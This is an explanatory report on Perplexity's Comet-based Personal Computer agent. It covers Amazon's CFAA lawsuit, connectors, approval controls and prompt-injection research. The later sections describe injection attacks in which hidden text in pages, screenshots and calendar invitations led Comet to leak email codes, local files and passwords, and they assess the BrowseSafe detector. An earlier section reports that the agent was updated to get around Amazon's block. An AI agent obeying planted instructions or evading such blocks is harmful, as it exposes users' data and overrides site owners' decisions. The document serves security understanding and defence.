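In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity over the assistant built into its Comet browser. The court record contains the clearest public description of how an agent operates the browser, and Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) summarizes it. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser view on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The browser on the user's machine then carries out those instructions. Because Personal Computer also works through Comet, it likely uses the browser in exactly the same way, but Perplexity has not confirmed this.

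The browser's logged-in sessions let the agent do more than an ordinary web search. When a customer signs in to a website, the site stores a small file called a cookie in the browser, and the browser sends it back with each later request. The site treats those requests as the customer's, even when an agent is operating the browser, so the agent doesn't need the password. It can open the order history or download last month's invoice, and it can also place an order or change the delivery address.

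MacRumors reports that Personal Computer can use Comet to operate web-based tools that have no direct connector. Vendor 2 might be a small company whose customer portal is the only way for software to reach its data. If the user has signed in to the portal in Comet, the agent can look up the customer's own price there, which a public web search would not find. Sessions in Safari or Chrome do not carry over automatically, so someone who normally uses another browser may have to sign in again in Comet.

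No separate permission limits what the agent may do within an account. The website can't easily determine whether the customer wants to view an invoice or cancel a subscription, so any limit has to come from Perplexity's software or the user's approval. Pages can also contain text meant to mislead the agent, which a later section covers.

Many failures have ordinary causes. The session may expire, so the agent gets a login page instead of the portal, or the site may require a code from the user's phone. A redesign can move the download button. Some companies try to keep agents off their sites altogether, as Amazon has done.

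### Amazon's lawsuit

The dispute began before Comet's release, when Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products did not have permission to use the Amazon store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to give the assistant its own user-agent string, the short label that identifies a browser to a website. A separate label would have allowed Amazon to identify the assistant and block it.

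According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier against Comet on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got around it. Amazon says it contacted Srinivas twice in September and sent a formal letter on 31 October. It sued in November under two anti-hacking laws, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 and a similar Californian law.

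Amazon argues that an agent has to identify itself and respect a store's decision to refuse it. In its letter, Amazon (2025) also complained that Comet made shopping worse, for instance by not letting customers add a product to an existing delivery. It also pointed out that Perplexity's terms give the company broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe.

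Perplexity replied that it stores users' credentials only on their own machines (Insurance Journal, 2025). This does not fully answer Amazon's point, because a company's terms can allow it to collect more than its software currently does. Perplexity also accused Amazon of caring mainly about showing shoppers advertisements, which Amazon disputes. Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute, since Amazon is developing its own shopping agents.

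Perplexity's main argument in court was that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* takes a similar view. Comet enters an account only after a real customer has logged in and handed over the task, so the agent doesn't bypass any access barrier. On this view, Perplexity may have behaved badly, but an anti-hacking law is the wrong way to enforce a website's terms.

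On 9 March 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. The court reasoned that the customers' permission was not enough because Amazon had not given its own. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, suspended the order during Perplexity's appeal, according to Retail Insight Network.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. It was the first federal appeals court to rule on how the anti-hacking law applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The judges interpreted "access" as entering a computer system and held that the user does this, using the assistant as a tool. The screenshots were important to this conclusion. Perplexity's servers exchange data with the user's computer,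 and only the user's computer exchanges data with Amazon. Cooley contrasts this with the earlier case *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the defendant's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook.

The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The latest ruling in the case came on 10 September, when the court refused Amazon's request, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

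The court judged only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far, and only under the two anti-hacking laws. It also noted that the answer might change for an agent that has more autonomy or communicates directly with a website's servers. Personal Computer therefore probably faces less legal risk when it uses Comet on the Mac than Computer would if it visited the same store from a browser on Perplexity's servers.

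Amazon has since changed its approach. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). It also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. If the disputed statement concerns how Comet communicates with Amazon, the accusation could matter a great deal, because the August ruling depended on how that communication works.

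The contract argument could affect users too. The evening before it filed the amended complaint, Amazon began blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, with a notice that access by an unauthorized agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Someone who uses Comet to shop on Amazon may have a strong defence against a hacking claim but still be breaking the terms of their own account.

### Online services through connectors

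A connector lets Computer exchange data with an online service without opening its website. HotHardware reports that more than 400 are available. Perplexity's *What is Computer?* lists Gmail, Outlook, GitHub, Slack and Notion, and business systems such as Snowflake and Salesforce. Connectors to online services also work in the cloud version of Computer, so most connectors do not depend on the Mac.

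If the user wants to find the email in which Vendor 2 promised a discount, the agent can use the Gmail connector to search for the vendor's address within a certain period. It receives the matching messages as text, with the sender, date and subject in labelled fields. If the connector has permission to send mail, the agent can also write to the vendor, subject to the approval rules in the next section.

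Connectors commonly use OAuth, a sign-in method in which the user signs in on the service's own page and sees what access Perplexity requests. If the user agrees, the service gives Perplexity a token, a code that stands for this permission. Perplexity never receives the password. In elmah.io's *Add MCP Server to Perplexity AI*, the user clicks a connector for elmah.io, an error-monitoring service, and signs in through a browser window. A checkmark then appears in Perplexity, but the user must still enable the connector on the page where they type their request.

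A token can grant less access than a password, for example by allowing the agent to read messages but not send them. The available limits depend on the service. If a mail provider offers access only to the whole mailbox, a user who wants the agent to find one message has to give it access to all of them. Users can disconnect a service from the menu beside it in the Connectors panel, and many services also let users cancel the token in the service's account settings.

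### Adding a connector with the Model Context Protocol

Users can add services that are not on Perplexity's list through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools. Without a standard, every AI product needs its own link to every service, so ten products and 400 services would need 4,000 links. If all of them use MCP, each has to support the standard only once, for a total of 410 implementations.

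The service, or someone else, runs a program called an MCP server, which provides a list of tools with each one's name, description and required inputs. An accounting service might have a tool that finds transactions and requires a start date and an end date. The agent calls these tools the same way it calls its built-in ones. The descriptions are in ordinary language, so a model can use a tool it has never encountered, but a poor description can lead it to choose the wrong one.

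Kick's *Connect Perplexity* gives the steps for adding Kick's own server. In the Connectors settings, the user chooses a custom connector, selects "Remote", and enters a name and the server's web address. The user then picks a sign-in method and reads a risk acknowledgement before adding the connector. Perplexity accepts OAuth, an API key or no sign-in. Anyone who obtains a key can use it until the owner cancels it. Kick describes the no-sign-in option as suitable for read-only public data.

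Intercom's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* explains that the customer-service company has separate server addresses for US and EU accounts, and users have to choose the one that matches their account. The expense service Ramp provides a second server with sample data, according to Ramp's *Perplexity*, so users can try the connection before giving an agent access to real transactions. Ramp also notes that only eligible Pro, Max and Enterprise plans support custom remote connectors.

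Companies often keep internal systems behind an extra layer of protection. Perplexity's *Adding custom remote connectors* describes support for one such layer, Cloudflare Access, which PayPal has used in a pilot. An administrator enters two extra codes, and Perplexity sends them with every request. Perplexity also tests the codes when the administrator creates the connector, so a wrong code causes an error immediately instead of during a later task.

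An MCP server can also run on the Mac itself if the user installs a helper program called PerplexityXPC. The user then enters a name for the server and the command that starts it. Perplexity's example is a server for AppleScript, which could give the agent scripting commands, though the built-in application control may already use them. This option suits people who are comfortable installing developer tools and who trust whoever wrote the server, because the program runs on their own machine, where a sandbox on Perplexity's servers can't contain it.

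### Why a connector is usually more reliable than clicking

These routes can overlap. For Slack, Personal Computer can operate the Mac application, open the website in Comet, or use the connector. Perplexity has not disclosed how Computer chooses among them, but the connector is usually the best choice when it supports the task.

One reason is that clicking takes more steps. To find a message, the agent may have to open the site, close a notice, select the search field, type, set a date filter and scroll through the results. If the job takes 15 steps and each works 98% of the time, the whole job will work only about 74% of the time (0.98¹⁵). A single connector request with the same 98% success rate would fail once in 50 attempts. These numbers are only an illustration. Perplexity has not published a comparison, and an agent that notices a failed click can often try again.

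Connectors also provide clearer data than web pages do. If a page shows "04/05", a model working from a screenshot has to guess whether the date is in April or May, while a connector can return the full date in a labelled field. A connector can also indicate that it has sent only the first 20 of 60 results, whereas an agent reading the page may miss results that appear only after scrolling.

Errors are also easier to handle with connectors. When a connector request fails, the service normally returns a reason, such as an expired token or a missing permission. After a failed click, the page may look unchanged, so the agent has to work out whether the site is slow or the click missed. This is especially a problem with a "Place order" button, because clicking again could buy the item twice.

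A service may limit how many requests a connector can make in an hour, and the connector often supports only some of what the website can do. For example, a shop's connector might retrieve past orders but be unable to start a refund. The agent could then find the order through the connector and switch to Comet for the refund.

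## Background work, user approval and undoing mistakes

A job can take hours, and Perplexity designed Personal Computer to keep working while the user does something else. Connectors and web research run on Perplexity's servers at any time of day. Steps on the Mac need it to be awake, and some steps need the user's permission, which is a problem if the user is asleep.

### Why Perplexity recommends a Mac mini

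Perplexity recommends a Mac mini for work that needs a machine available around the clock, according to MacRumors' *Perplexity Launches Personal Computer for Mac* (2026). OpenClaw users bought Mac minis for the same reason. Castellano writes that the agent then keeps working "even when your laptop is closed". This is because it runs on the Mac mini, so someone whose only Mac is a laptop doesn't get this benefit.

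When a Mac sleeps, macOS suspends nearly all ordinary programs, so the agent can't open a file or click a button. Sub-agents in the cloud could still finish their research, but anything that depends on a local folder would have to wait. Perplexity has not said how long a task waits for a sleeping Mac, or whether it resumes automatically when the Mac wakes.

Even a Mac mini needs the right settings to keep an agent running. macOS can put it to sleep when idle unless the owner turns that off. A system update may restart it overnight, and if the owner uses FileVault, Apple's disk encryption, the Mac then stays at the login screen until someone enters the password. A locked screen can also block an agent that works by taking screenshots and clicking. Leaving the Mac unlocked avoids that problem but lets anyone who walks up to it use the accounts on it.

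### Starting and approving a task from an iPhone

Users can start, pause or adjust a task on the Mac from an iPhone or another device. The agent then works until it needs an approval or a decision, according to HotHardware. Users could request a file from the Mac while away from home. Anyone who steals the phone while it is unlocked could also request files.

Perplexity's protection against this is two-factor authentication (2FA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Accounts differ on when the agent asks for it. In the launch post quoted by eWeek, Perplexity mentions 2FA in connection with starting a task from an iPhone. Castellano writes that it secures sessions on a Mac mini, and lists a separate "on-device authorization" for sensitive steps. AppleInsider reports that sensitive actions require 2FA. The first two accounts come from Perplexity and are consistent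 with each other, so 2FA probably protects the connection rather than each action. If so, it would keep a stranger out but wouldn't stop the agent from making a mistake in a session the owner had opened.

heise online describes another use of the phone, in which Perplexity wants access to it to confirm 2FA requests, and calls this probably the most dangerous step of the setup. A second factor works best on a separate device. If one phone starts the task, approves its actions and confirms the security checks, whoever holds that phone unlocked can do all three.

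### How Computer decides when to notify the user

Since May, Computer has sent notifications when a task finishes and when it needs an approval, a sign-in or a clarification. Computer determines when and where to send them, according to the 11 May notes copied by Releasebot. In June, Perplexity moved confirmations, questions and sign-in requests into the box where users type their instructions, so users no longer have to search the thread for them.

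Computer notifies the user about recurring work only when a run produces something new or noteworthy. Perplexity's *Scheduled Tasks in Computer* gives the example of an hourly inbox check that finds no new replies and sends no alert. Notifications can arrive in the app, on a phone, through the web browser or by email.

This saves the user from 24 useless alerts a day, but when no alert arrives, the user can't tell whether the inbox is empty or the model misclassified an important message as routine. Users can check the run history, or set their own condition instead of relying on the model, such as an alert only when a price falls by more than 5%.

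### Scheduled tasks and Automations

To create a scheduled task, the user describes the job and how often it should run. Computer proposes a schedule, points out that every run uses credits, and waits for the user to confirm. A task can run at most once an hour, and one conversation can have up to 15 scheduled tasks. The tasks run in the cloud, so the user can close their laptop.

Most runs start with a new agent that has not seen the earlier conversation. That suits a price check, but the agent may miss a warning the user gave in that conversation unless the task's instructions include it. Computer uses a different type of run, with more context and tools, for jobs such as producing a document or operating a browser.

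If an agent gets stuck, it should mark the task "Needs attention" and notify the user instead of guessing. When a connector's sign-in has expired, Computer asks the user to reconnect, and after repeated failures it may stop the task to save credits. If the user has run out of credits, a scheduled task skips that run, but the schedule resumes once the user has more.

Perplexity has given conflicting information about whether users can pause scheduled tasks. In its notes of 27 March, it promised that users could pause or cancel each one. According to a June copy of its help page, tasks could not be paused and stopping one removed it permanently, so anyone who wanted to suspend a task had to recreate it afterwards.

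In October Perplexity introduced Automations, which can start on a schedule or in response to an event in a connected app. In one of its examples, a supplier emails about a delay, and Computer identifies the affected orders and drafts a recovery plan. Perplexity had already advertised triggers for email, calendars, flights and files, but an Automation can also build on its earlier runs and pause for review before "consequential actions". Perplexity does not define that phrase in its October notes.

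An event trigger also gives other people some control over when the agent works. If every supplier email starts a run, a supplier who writes often can use up the owner's credits. Any supplier can also send the agent text while nobody is watching, and that text may contain hostile instructions, a risk the next section covers.

### Teammates

In November, Perplexity launched Teammates, agents that plan their own tasks to fill a role, such as tracking competitors, whereas an Automation repeats a task the user has described. Sugue (2026), in *Perplexity launches Teammates AI agents for Max users*, reports that Teammates is a research preview for individual Max subscribers. Pro subscribers don't have it, and neither Enterprise plan includes it by default. On 13 November it was still available only on the web, with an iOS version to follow, according to Levytam (2026), in *Perplexity Launches 'Teammates'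 AI Agents for Ongoing Projects*.

*Perplexity Launches 'Teammates', Always-On AI Agents For Work* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that each Teammate has its own thread, desktop and browser. The desktop is a virtual machine, or simulated computer, in the cloud, according to *Perplexity Teammates Work Overnight, Costing $200 Monthly* (Cross, 2026). A Teammate can therefore keep working after the user closes the tab, without a Mac mini. Cross adds that it turns to a person when it gets stuck, for example after 15 minutes of unsuccessful debugging. Perplexity's notes mention the user's tools and memory but not files on the Mac, so it is unclear whether a Teammate can reach those files.

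One of Perplexity's suggested instructions asks a Teammate to draft replies to customer emails and adds, "Check with me before any refund." The approval rule is a sentence written by the user, and a model has to interpret it. Read literally, it doesn't cover a free replacement or a discount on the next order, which also cost the business money. Teammates can also message colleagues in Slack, so a mistake may reach other people before the user reviews the result.

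### Who decides what counts as sensitive

Perplexity promised in March that sensitive actions would require user approval, but it has not published a list of those actions or a rule for identifying them. Its software therefore determines which actions need approval, and users find out when a prompt appears or fails to appear.

Perplexity's main example of what Computer can do is a single request that leads to competitor research, a slide deck and an email to the team, with no step for the user in between. In an example in the June release notes, the user asks Computer to draft an email and wait for approval before sending it. The user would not need to ask for this if sending always required approval. Perplexity may treat an instruction to "email it to the team" as permission to send, which is reasonable when the user has named the recipients, although the user has not yet seen the slides.

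Perplexity has since added two controls that depend less on its own judgement. The first, introduced in May, is a plan preview for long or expensive tasks. The user can change the scope before any sub-agent starts, when a misunderstanding is easiest to fix. But a plan that includes "email the supplier" doesn't show the email itself, so approving the plan can't replace reading the message.

The second is "Always ask", which arrived in August. Users can set it for an individual connector tool, such as the one that sends mail through Gmail. Computer then pauses before using the tool, whether or not the action is sensitive, and the user can approve that one action, allow the tool for the rest of the thread, or refuse.

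The connector setting may not cover every way of doing the same task. Personal Computer can also send an email by operating Apple's Mail app or opening Gmail in Comet, neither of which uses the connector. Perplexity has not said whether the setting affects those methods. A user who wants a firm rule for all outgoing mail would have to test each one.

Other companies offer similar choices. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* describes switches for each connector's individual functions, and OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes an option to allow future low-risk actions, though riskier ones may still need confirmation. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* explains that users can approve each action, have the software review actions and block unsafe ones, or skip approval. Perplexity's setting is easier to predict than a review by software, but it works only for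 the tools a user has thought to restrict.

### How one approval can cover a year of messages

If a user allows a tool for the rest of a thread, recurring runs in that thread inherit the permission. Perplexity presents this as a convenience, giving the example of a summary that Computer posts to Slack every Monday under the user's earlier approval.

This rule saves the user from having to be available every Monday morning, but it also means that one tap permits 52 posts a year. The user can have read at most the first post when approving, because the later ones haven't been written yet. The approval covers the whole tool, and the notes don't describe a way to limit it to one Slack channel, one recipient or one month.

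Perplexity announced Automations, which pause before consequential actions, six weeks after this rule. It has not explained whether a later run still pauses before such an action when the user has already granted permission for the thread. Until it does, the safer choice for a recurring task that sends messages is to approve each message or have the agent stop at a draft.

### A supplier email, from request to reply

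Suppose a supplier writes that an order will arrive two weeks late. The user asks Personal Computer, from an iPhone, to update the delivery date in a spreadsheet on the Mac and reply to the supplier. The user has set Gmail's sending tool to "Always ask". The table shows what would happen at each step, as far as Perplexity has described it.

| Step | Does the agent pause? | What record remains | What the user can undo |
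|---|---|---|---|
| The user sends the request | Possibly for a 2FA check | The request in the thread | The user can stop the task |
| The agent reads the supplier's email | Not normally | The step in the session record | Nothing has changed in the mailbox |
| The agent changes the date in the spreadsheet | Undisclosed | The old and new text in the thread | The user can restore the old date |
| The agent drafts the reply | No | The draft | The user can edit or delete it |
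| The agent sends the reply | Yes, because of "Always ask" | The session record and Gmail's Sent folder | Nothing, once the email has arrived |

The agent pauses for approval at the right point, after writing the message and before sending it. Catching a mistake still depends on what the user can see. If the supplier wrote about order 1184 and the draft refers to order 1148, the reply will look fine on a phone screen. The user would need the original email beside it to notice the error, and the spreadsheet may already have the wrong delivery date.

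If the user turned this into an Automation and allowed the sending tool for the whole thread, Personal Computer could skip the pause in the last row and send the same mistake straight to the supplier.

### What undo and the stop switch can do

Perplexity describes the agent's actions as reversible. After the April launch, Gadget Hacks' *Perplexity Personal Computer for Mac Explained* noted that Perplexity had not explained what "reversible" covers in difficult cases. At the time of the May release, heise online wrote that the claim still had to be proven in tests.

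Perplexity added its clearest tool for checking file changes on 4 May. When Computer edits a file, the thread shows removed text with a minus sign and added text with a plus sign. The user can see, for example, that "14 June" became "28 June" and put the old date back. This works well for a few lines, but a long list of changes to a spreadsheet or slide deck is much harder to check. The display does not necessarily include a button to reverse a change.

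Users who set up Time Machine, the Mac's backup system, beforehand can restore earlier versions of their files without relying on the agent. Time Machine normally makes a copy every hour, so it can't recover a file that the agent created and overwrote between two backups. Restoring an old version also removes any work the user has done in the file since, so it is best to check changes soon after the agent finishes.

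Sent messages are hard to undo because the recipient has a copy. Apple's Mail can hold an outgoing email for a few seconds, and its Messages app lets people withdraw an iMessage within two minutes. If the agent sends a message while the user is asleep, neither feature helps, and the user can only send a correction. Online orders can be easier to undo, because the shop may accept a cancellation until it has packed the goods.

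The stop switch prevents further actions but doesn't undo earlier ones. Gadget Hacks reports that it halts the agent immediately. Mistral AI is more cautious about the stop button in its own product and tells users to treat an action as done if it has already reached an outside system. The same must be true of Perplexity's switch, because stopping the agent doesn't recall an email already sent through Gmail. Stopping can also leave a job half finished, for example with only 40 of 100 files renamed. The main limitation is that somebody has to be watching to use the switch, and background work is supposed to make that unnecessary.

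### Records for individuals and for companies

Perplexity promised a full record of every session. Individual users can follow a task in its thread, and since 29 May a panel beside the conversation has shown live progress, finished files and credits used. The record is most useful when users can check it against something else, such as the Sent folder or the file itself, because if the agent clicked the wrong conversation in Messages, the record might show only a successful click.

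Perplexity offers a more formal log only to Enterprise customers with at least 50 seats or at least one Enterprise Max user, according to its *Audit Logs*. The log covers users' requests, the agent's steps and the answers, with the time, the user's email address and the network address. Perplexity sends the entries in real time to a server the company chooses. If that server rejects an entry, Perplexity records an error, and it advises companies to watch for failed deliveries.

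It is less clear how much of the work on a Mac the log includes. Morales writes in *Computer for Enterprise* that it captures all Computer activity, including tasks and connector use. The published list of event types has an entry for actions in Comet but none for editing a local file or operating a Mac application, though Perplexity may record these under another type. A company that needs evidence of local changes should have the agent edit a test file and check that the edit appears in the log before relying on it.

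Enterprise administrators can also switch Computer off, limit it to certain members and block individual connectors for everyone. Since March they have been able to restrict internet access from Computer's sandboxes. Individuals can get part of the same effect by not connecting a service, but no one else enforces that choice.

### Approval fatigue

Approval keeps a user in control only if the user reads the request, and research on older kinds of permission prompt suggests that many users may not. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) studied the screen that used to list an app's permissions before installation. Only 17% of participants paid attention to it, and 3% of those surveyed online correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

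Repetition makes this worse. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) measured people's brain activity in a scanner as they viewed security warnings. Activity in the areas that process images dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared. The drop was smaller when the warning's appearance changed.

There is less evidence about agents. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of the requests were probably fine, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness, but users could still get into the habit of approving without reading. If one request in 200 is harmful, someone who approves everything is right 99.5% of the time, and each harmless approval makes the next prompt seem less worth reading.

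The usual reply is that people ignore prompts because they see too many bad ones. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), a study of more than 25 million browser warnings, found that people do stop for some of them. Users clicked past fewer than a quarter of the malware and phishing warnings in both Chrome and Firefox. They clicked past about 70% of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate but only 33% of Firefox's, which suggests that design matters, although the two browsers also had different users. People probably heed an agent's approval prompts somewhat less often than malware warnings, because a browser shows a malware warning when it has detected a danger, while an approval prompt usually interrupts something the user asked for.

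Anthropic found that running its coding agent in a sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use, because actions confined to the sandbox no longer needed approval. Seeing fewer prompts doesn't necessarily lead users to make better decisions about the ones that remain. Perplexity hasn't published how many prompts its users see or how often they refuse them.

It makes sense to save approval in Personal Computer for actions the user can't undo. The agent can read and draft without asking, while tools that send messages, spend money or delete records stay on "Always ask", with permission for one action at a time. The user can then block an email to a supplier, but not the decisions the agent made before writing it. A better approval prompt would show the finished reply next to the supplier's original message, so the user could spot a wrong order number without leaving the screen.

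## Hostile instructions hidden in pages, messages and files

When a user asks Personal Computer to go through supplier invoices, the agent reads text that the suppliers wrote. One invoice could contain an instruction for the agent to send the rest of the folder elsewhere. If the agent follows that instruction as though it came from the user, the supplier has carried out a prompt injection.

Hostile instructions are already common on the web. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Perplexity and two American universities, examined pages that a browser agent in public use had read between September 2025 and September 2026. It identified about 58,000 pages with an instruction meant to divert an agent from its task. The final test set, which also includes some invented attacks, has 8,432 attacks in shared documents and 3,654 in emails and other messages.

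### Why a model can mistake data for an instruction

Most software keeps instructions and data apart. A spreadsheet program doesn't delete a file because a cell contains the words "delete this file". When programmers have failed to separate the two, attackers have exploited the mistake, for example by typing database commands into a website's search box. Programmers usually prevent this by sending the visitor's text to the database separately from the command, so that the database never runs the text as a command.

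A language model receives instructions and other text through the same channel. The program around it labels each piece of text as the developer's rules, the user's request or a tool's result, then joins the text and labels into one sequence. Training teaches the model to give some labels priority, and newer models are generally better at this. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the labels "a learned convention rather than a hard security guarantee". The paper, Perplexity's response to a request for information from NIST, the US standards agency, adds that models tend to favour recent text and that their training rewards compliance. In the middle of a task, the most recent text is often a web page or an email.

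A developer can't just tell the model to ignore every instruction in outside text, because users often want the agent to follow some of them, as with the to-do list in Notes. An invoice contains payment instructions, and a colleague's email may ask for a document the user wants to send. The agent has to work out whose wishes the text expresses, and a skilled attacker writes text that makes this hard.

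### Private files, outside text and a way to send data out

An agent can leak private information to a stranger if it has access to that information, reads text the stranger wrote, and can send data out. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the leak. Personal Computer meets all three once a user connects a folder and gives it a task that involves the web.

An agent's ability to send data out is the hardest to block. Blocking email isn't enough, because a browser transmits data whenever it requests a page, and the page's address can contain information. Even if an agent can't send data out, hostile text could lead it to delete files, or to recommend one vendor when another offers the same quality for less, which Li and colleagues also count as a security failure.

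Dividing the work among sub-agents helps somewhat, because a hostile vendor page can't get the invoice amounts from a price-lookup sub-agent that never received them. But each sub-agent reports back to the orchestrator, which may have wider access. Li and colleagues warn that an attacker can use an agent with few privileges to steer one with more, and that errors and hostile instructions can persist in workspaces the agents share.

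### What researchers found in Comet

Most of the public evidence concerns the Comet browser. Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test it before launch. According to the firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), four injection techniques could extract private information from a user's Gmail through the browser's assistant.

In August 2025 Brave, which makes a competing browser, published a similar finding. Chaikin and Sahib explain in *Agentic Browser Security* that Comet passed part of a web page to its model without distinguishing it from the user's request. In their demonstration, a user asked for a summary of a forum page where a stranger had hidden an instruction. The stranger could then use a code from the user's email to take over the user's Perplexity account.

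Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, but that protection didn't help here because the assistant could use every account the user had open, much as the user could.

Perplexity released a first fix within two days of Brave's report, but Brave found it incomplete. Brave tested again on 13 August and thought the problem was solved. After publication, it added a note that Perplexity had still not fully mitigated this kind of attack. PPC Land quotes Perplexity's head of communications as saying the vulnerability was fixed. Both statements could be true if Perplexity had blocked Brave's demonstration but not every variation of it.

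Brave followed up in October 2025 with *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, in which the instructions were in an image of the page. This matters for Personal Computer because, according to the court record in the Amazon case, Comet's assistant works from screenshots.

The most serious findings came from Zenity, a company that sells security software for agents. Zenity (2026) reported that a calendar invitation could lead Comet to read files on the user's computer and send their contents to an outsider. The user only had to ask Comet to deal with the invitation, and still received the expected answer. A second attack could reach passwords in the password manager 1Password if the user had given Comet access to it.

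| Finding | At risk | Perplexity's response | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave, August 2025 | Email and the user's Perplexity account | First fix on 27 July; later said the flaw was fixed | Disputed: Brave reported the problem again after publication |
| Brave, October 2025 | Whatever Comet's assistant could reach | None in Brave's timeline | None in Brave's timeline |
| Zenity, March 2026, files | Files on the user's computer | Rated the flaw critical and blocked the agent's access to files | Zenity confirmed it on 13 February 2026 |
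| Zenity, March 2026, passwords | Single passwords or the whole 1Password account | Changed the browser agent | Before disclosure on 3 March 2026 |

Perplexity took 114 days to close the file problem. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* dates the report to 22 October 2025 and Perplexity's first fix to 23 January. Zenity got around that fix four days later, and Perplexity had to issue another. The final fix is a rule in Comet's code that stops the agent from opening local files in the browser, whatever the model outputs. Users can still open them by hand.

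Protecting passwords depends partly on the user. The Decoder reports that Comet's file block is on by default, but that users have to turn on 1Password's extra confirmations and choose which websites Comet's assistant may not visit. A second sign-in factor would have stopped an attacker from taking over a whole 1Password account, but not from stealing individual passwords.

In November 2025 the security company SquareX said that a hidden function in one of Comet's built-in extensions could run commands on the user's machine, so anyone who broke into Perplexity's website could reach its users' devices. Perplexity called the report "entirely false", according to TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*, and said that a person had to carry out the attack manually with developer mode turned on. SquareX then noticed an undocumented update that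 appeared to disable the function, according to Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks*. The update suggests that Perplexity saw some reason to change the function, but it doesn't show that the attack would have worked on an ordinary user's computer.

### What carries over to Personal Computer

Personal Computer uses Comet for websites, so a page that can mislead Comet's assistant could probably mislead Personal Computer. Comet's fixes should also protect Personal Computer. The risk to passwords applies if the user keeps a password manager unlocked in Comet.

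The file block stops the browser from opening local files, but Personal Computer can still read them, because reading connected folders is one of its main functions. Zenity had to trick Comet into opening private files. A Personal Computer user may have already asked it to open them, in which case hostile text only has to influence what it does with the contents. The main limit is which folders the user chooses to connect.

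No researcher appears to have publicly disclosed a flaw in Personal Computer itself by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that it is safe, because the product has been on sale for less than eight months and Brave and Zenity both tested Comet, an older product.

The nearest case involves Computer's cloud sandbox. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that the researcher Yousif Astarabadi extracted a credential from it in March and believed he had Perplexity's master key for Claude. Perplexity co-founder Denis Yarats replied that it was a temporary token for Astarabadi's own account and that the system had billed him for its use. Perplexity revoked the token. Astarabadi accepted the correction but pointed out that the token had worked from his own laptop, outside the sandbox. A hostile web page might therefore obtain another user's token, which would work until it expired.

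Adversa AI's *Perplexity Computer Agent Security Risks*, an undated rating by a security vendor, describes the sandbox as an isolated virtual machine that raw credentials never reach. That conflicts with what Astarabadi found, unless Perplexity changed the design afterwards or Adversa AI doesn't count temporary tokens as raw credentials.

### BrowseSafe, Perplexity's detector

Perplexity's best-documented defence is BrowseSafe, which checks outside text before the agent uses it. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers mark every tool that can return outside text, including tools for email, calendars and uploaded files. Whenever the agent uses one, a separate model checks the raw text for hostile instructions, because a summary might leave them out. The check runs while the agent's main model plans its next step, so it adds little or no delay.

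The detector divides long pages into pieces and blocks the whole page if any piece looks hostile. The agent receives a notice instead of the page, so it can change its plan and tell the user. The notice leaves out the details of the attack, since the agent might otherwise follow the instruction while explaining it.

Zhang and colleagues built a set of 14,719 pages, some with attacks and some with harmless features that resemble them, such as the hidden form fields many websites use. On the pages they reserved for testing, the detector caught 84.1% of the attacks. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.904. The highest-scoring general-purpose model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.863.

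The comparison favours BrowseSafe somewhat, because its developers had trained it on pages from the same collection. Its score rose slightly, to 0.935, on websites missing from its training, but fell to 0.788 when attacks were in parts of the page where its training examples had none. The lower score shows a significant weakness, because an attacker can choose where to put the text. This version also processed only text and would have missed the kind of attack Brave reported that October.

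Perplexity set the detector to flag about 1% of harmless pages. If one page in 10,000 contained an attack, then out of a million pages the detector would catch about 84 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flag about 10,000 harmless pages. More than 99% of its alarms would be false, and blocking that many harmless pages would disrupt a lot of ordinary work.

The data behind BrowseSafe++ suggest that this happens in practice. A classifier in the browser agent had flagged about 603,000 pages. Chen and colleagues ran these and more than half a million others through three models, and kept the roughly 58,000 that the models classified as hostile by majority vote. Even if all of those had been flagged, the vote confirmed at most about one flagged page in nine as hostile.

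### How the newest version holds up

BrowseSafe++, from October 2026, corrects several faults in the first test set. Most of its attacks come from real websites. Each hostile page is paired with a copy that is identical except for the attack, so a detector can't score well by learning that attacks tend to appear on certain kinds of page. The set also includes screenshots.

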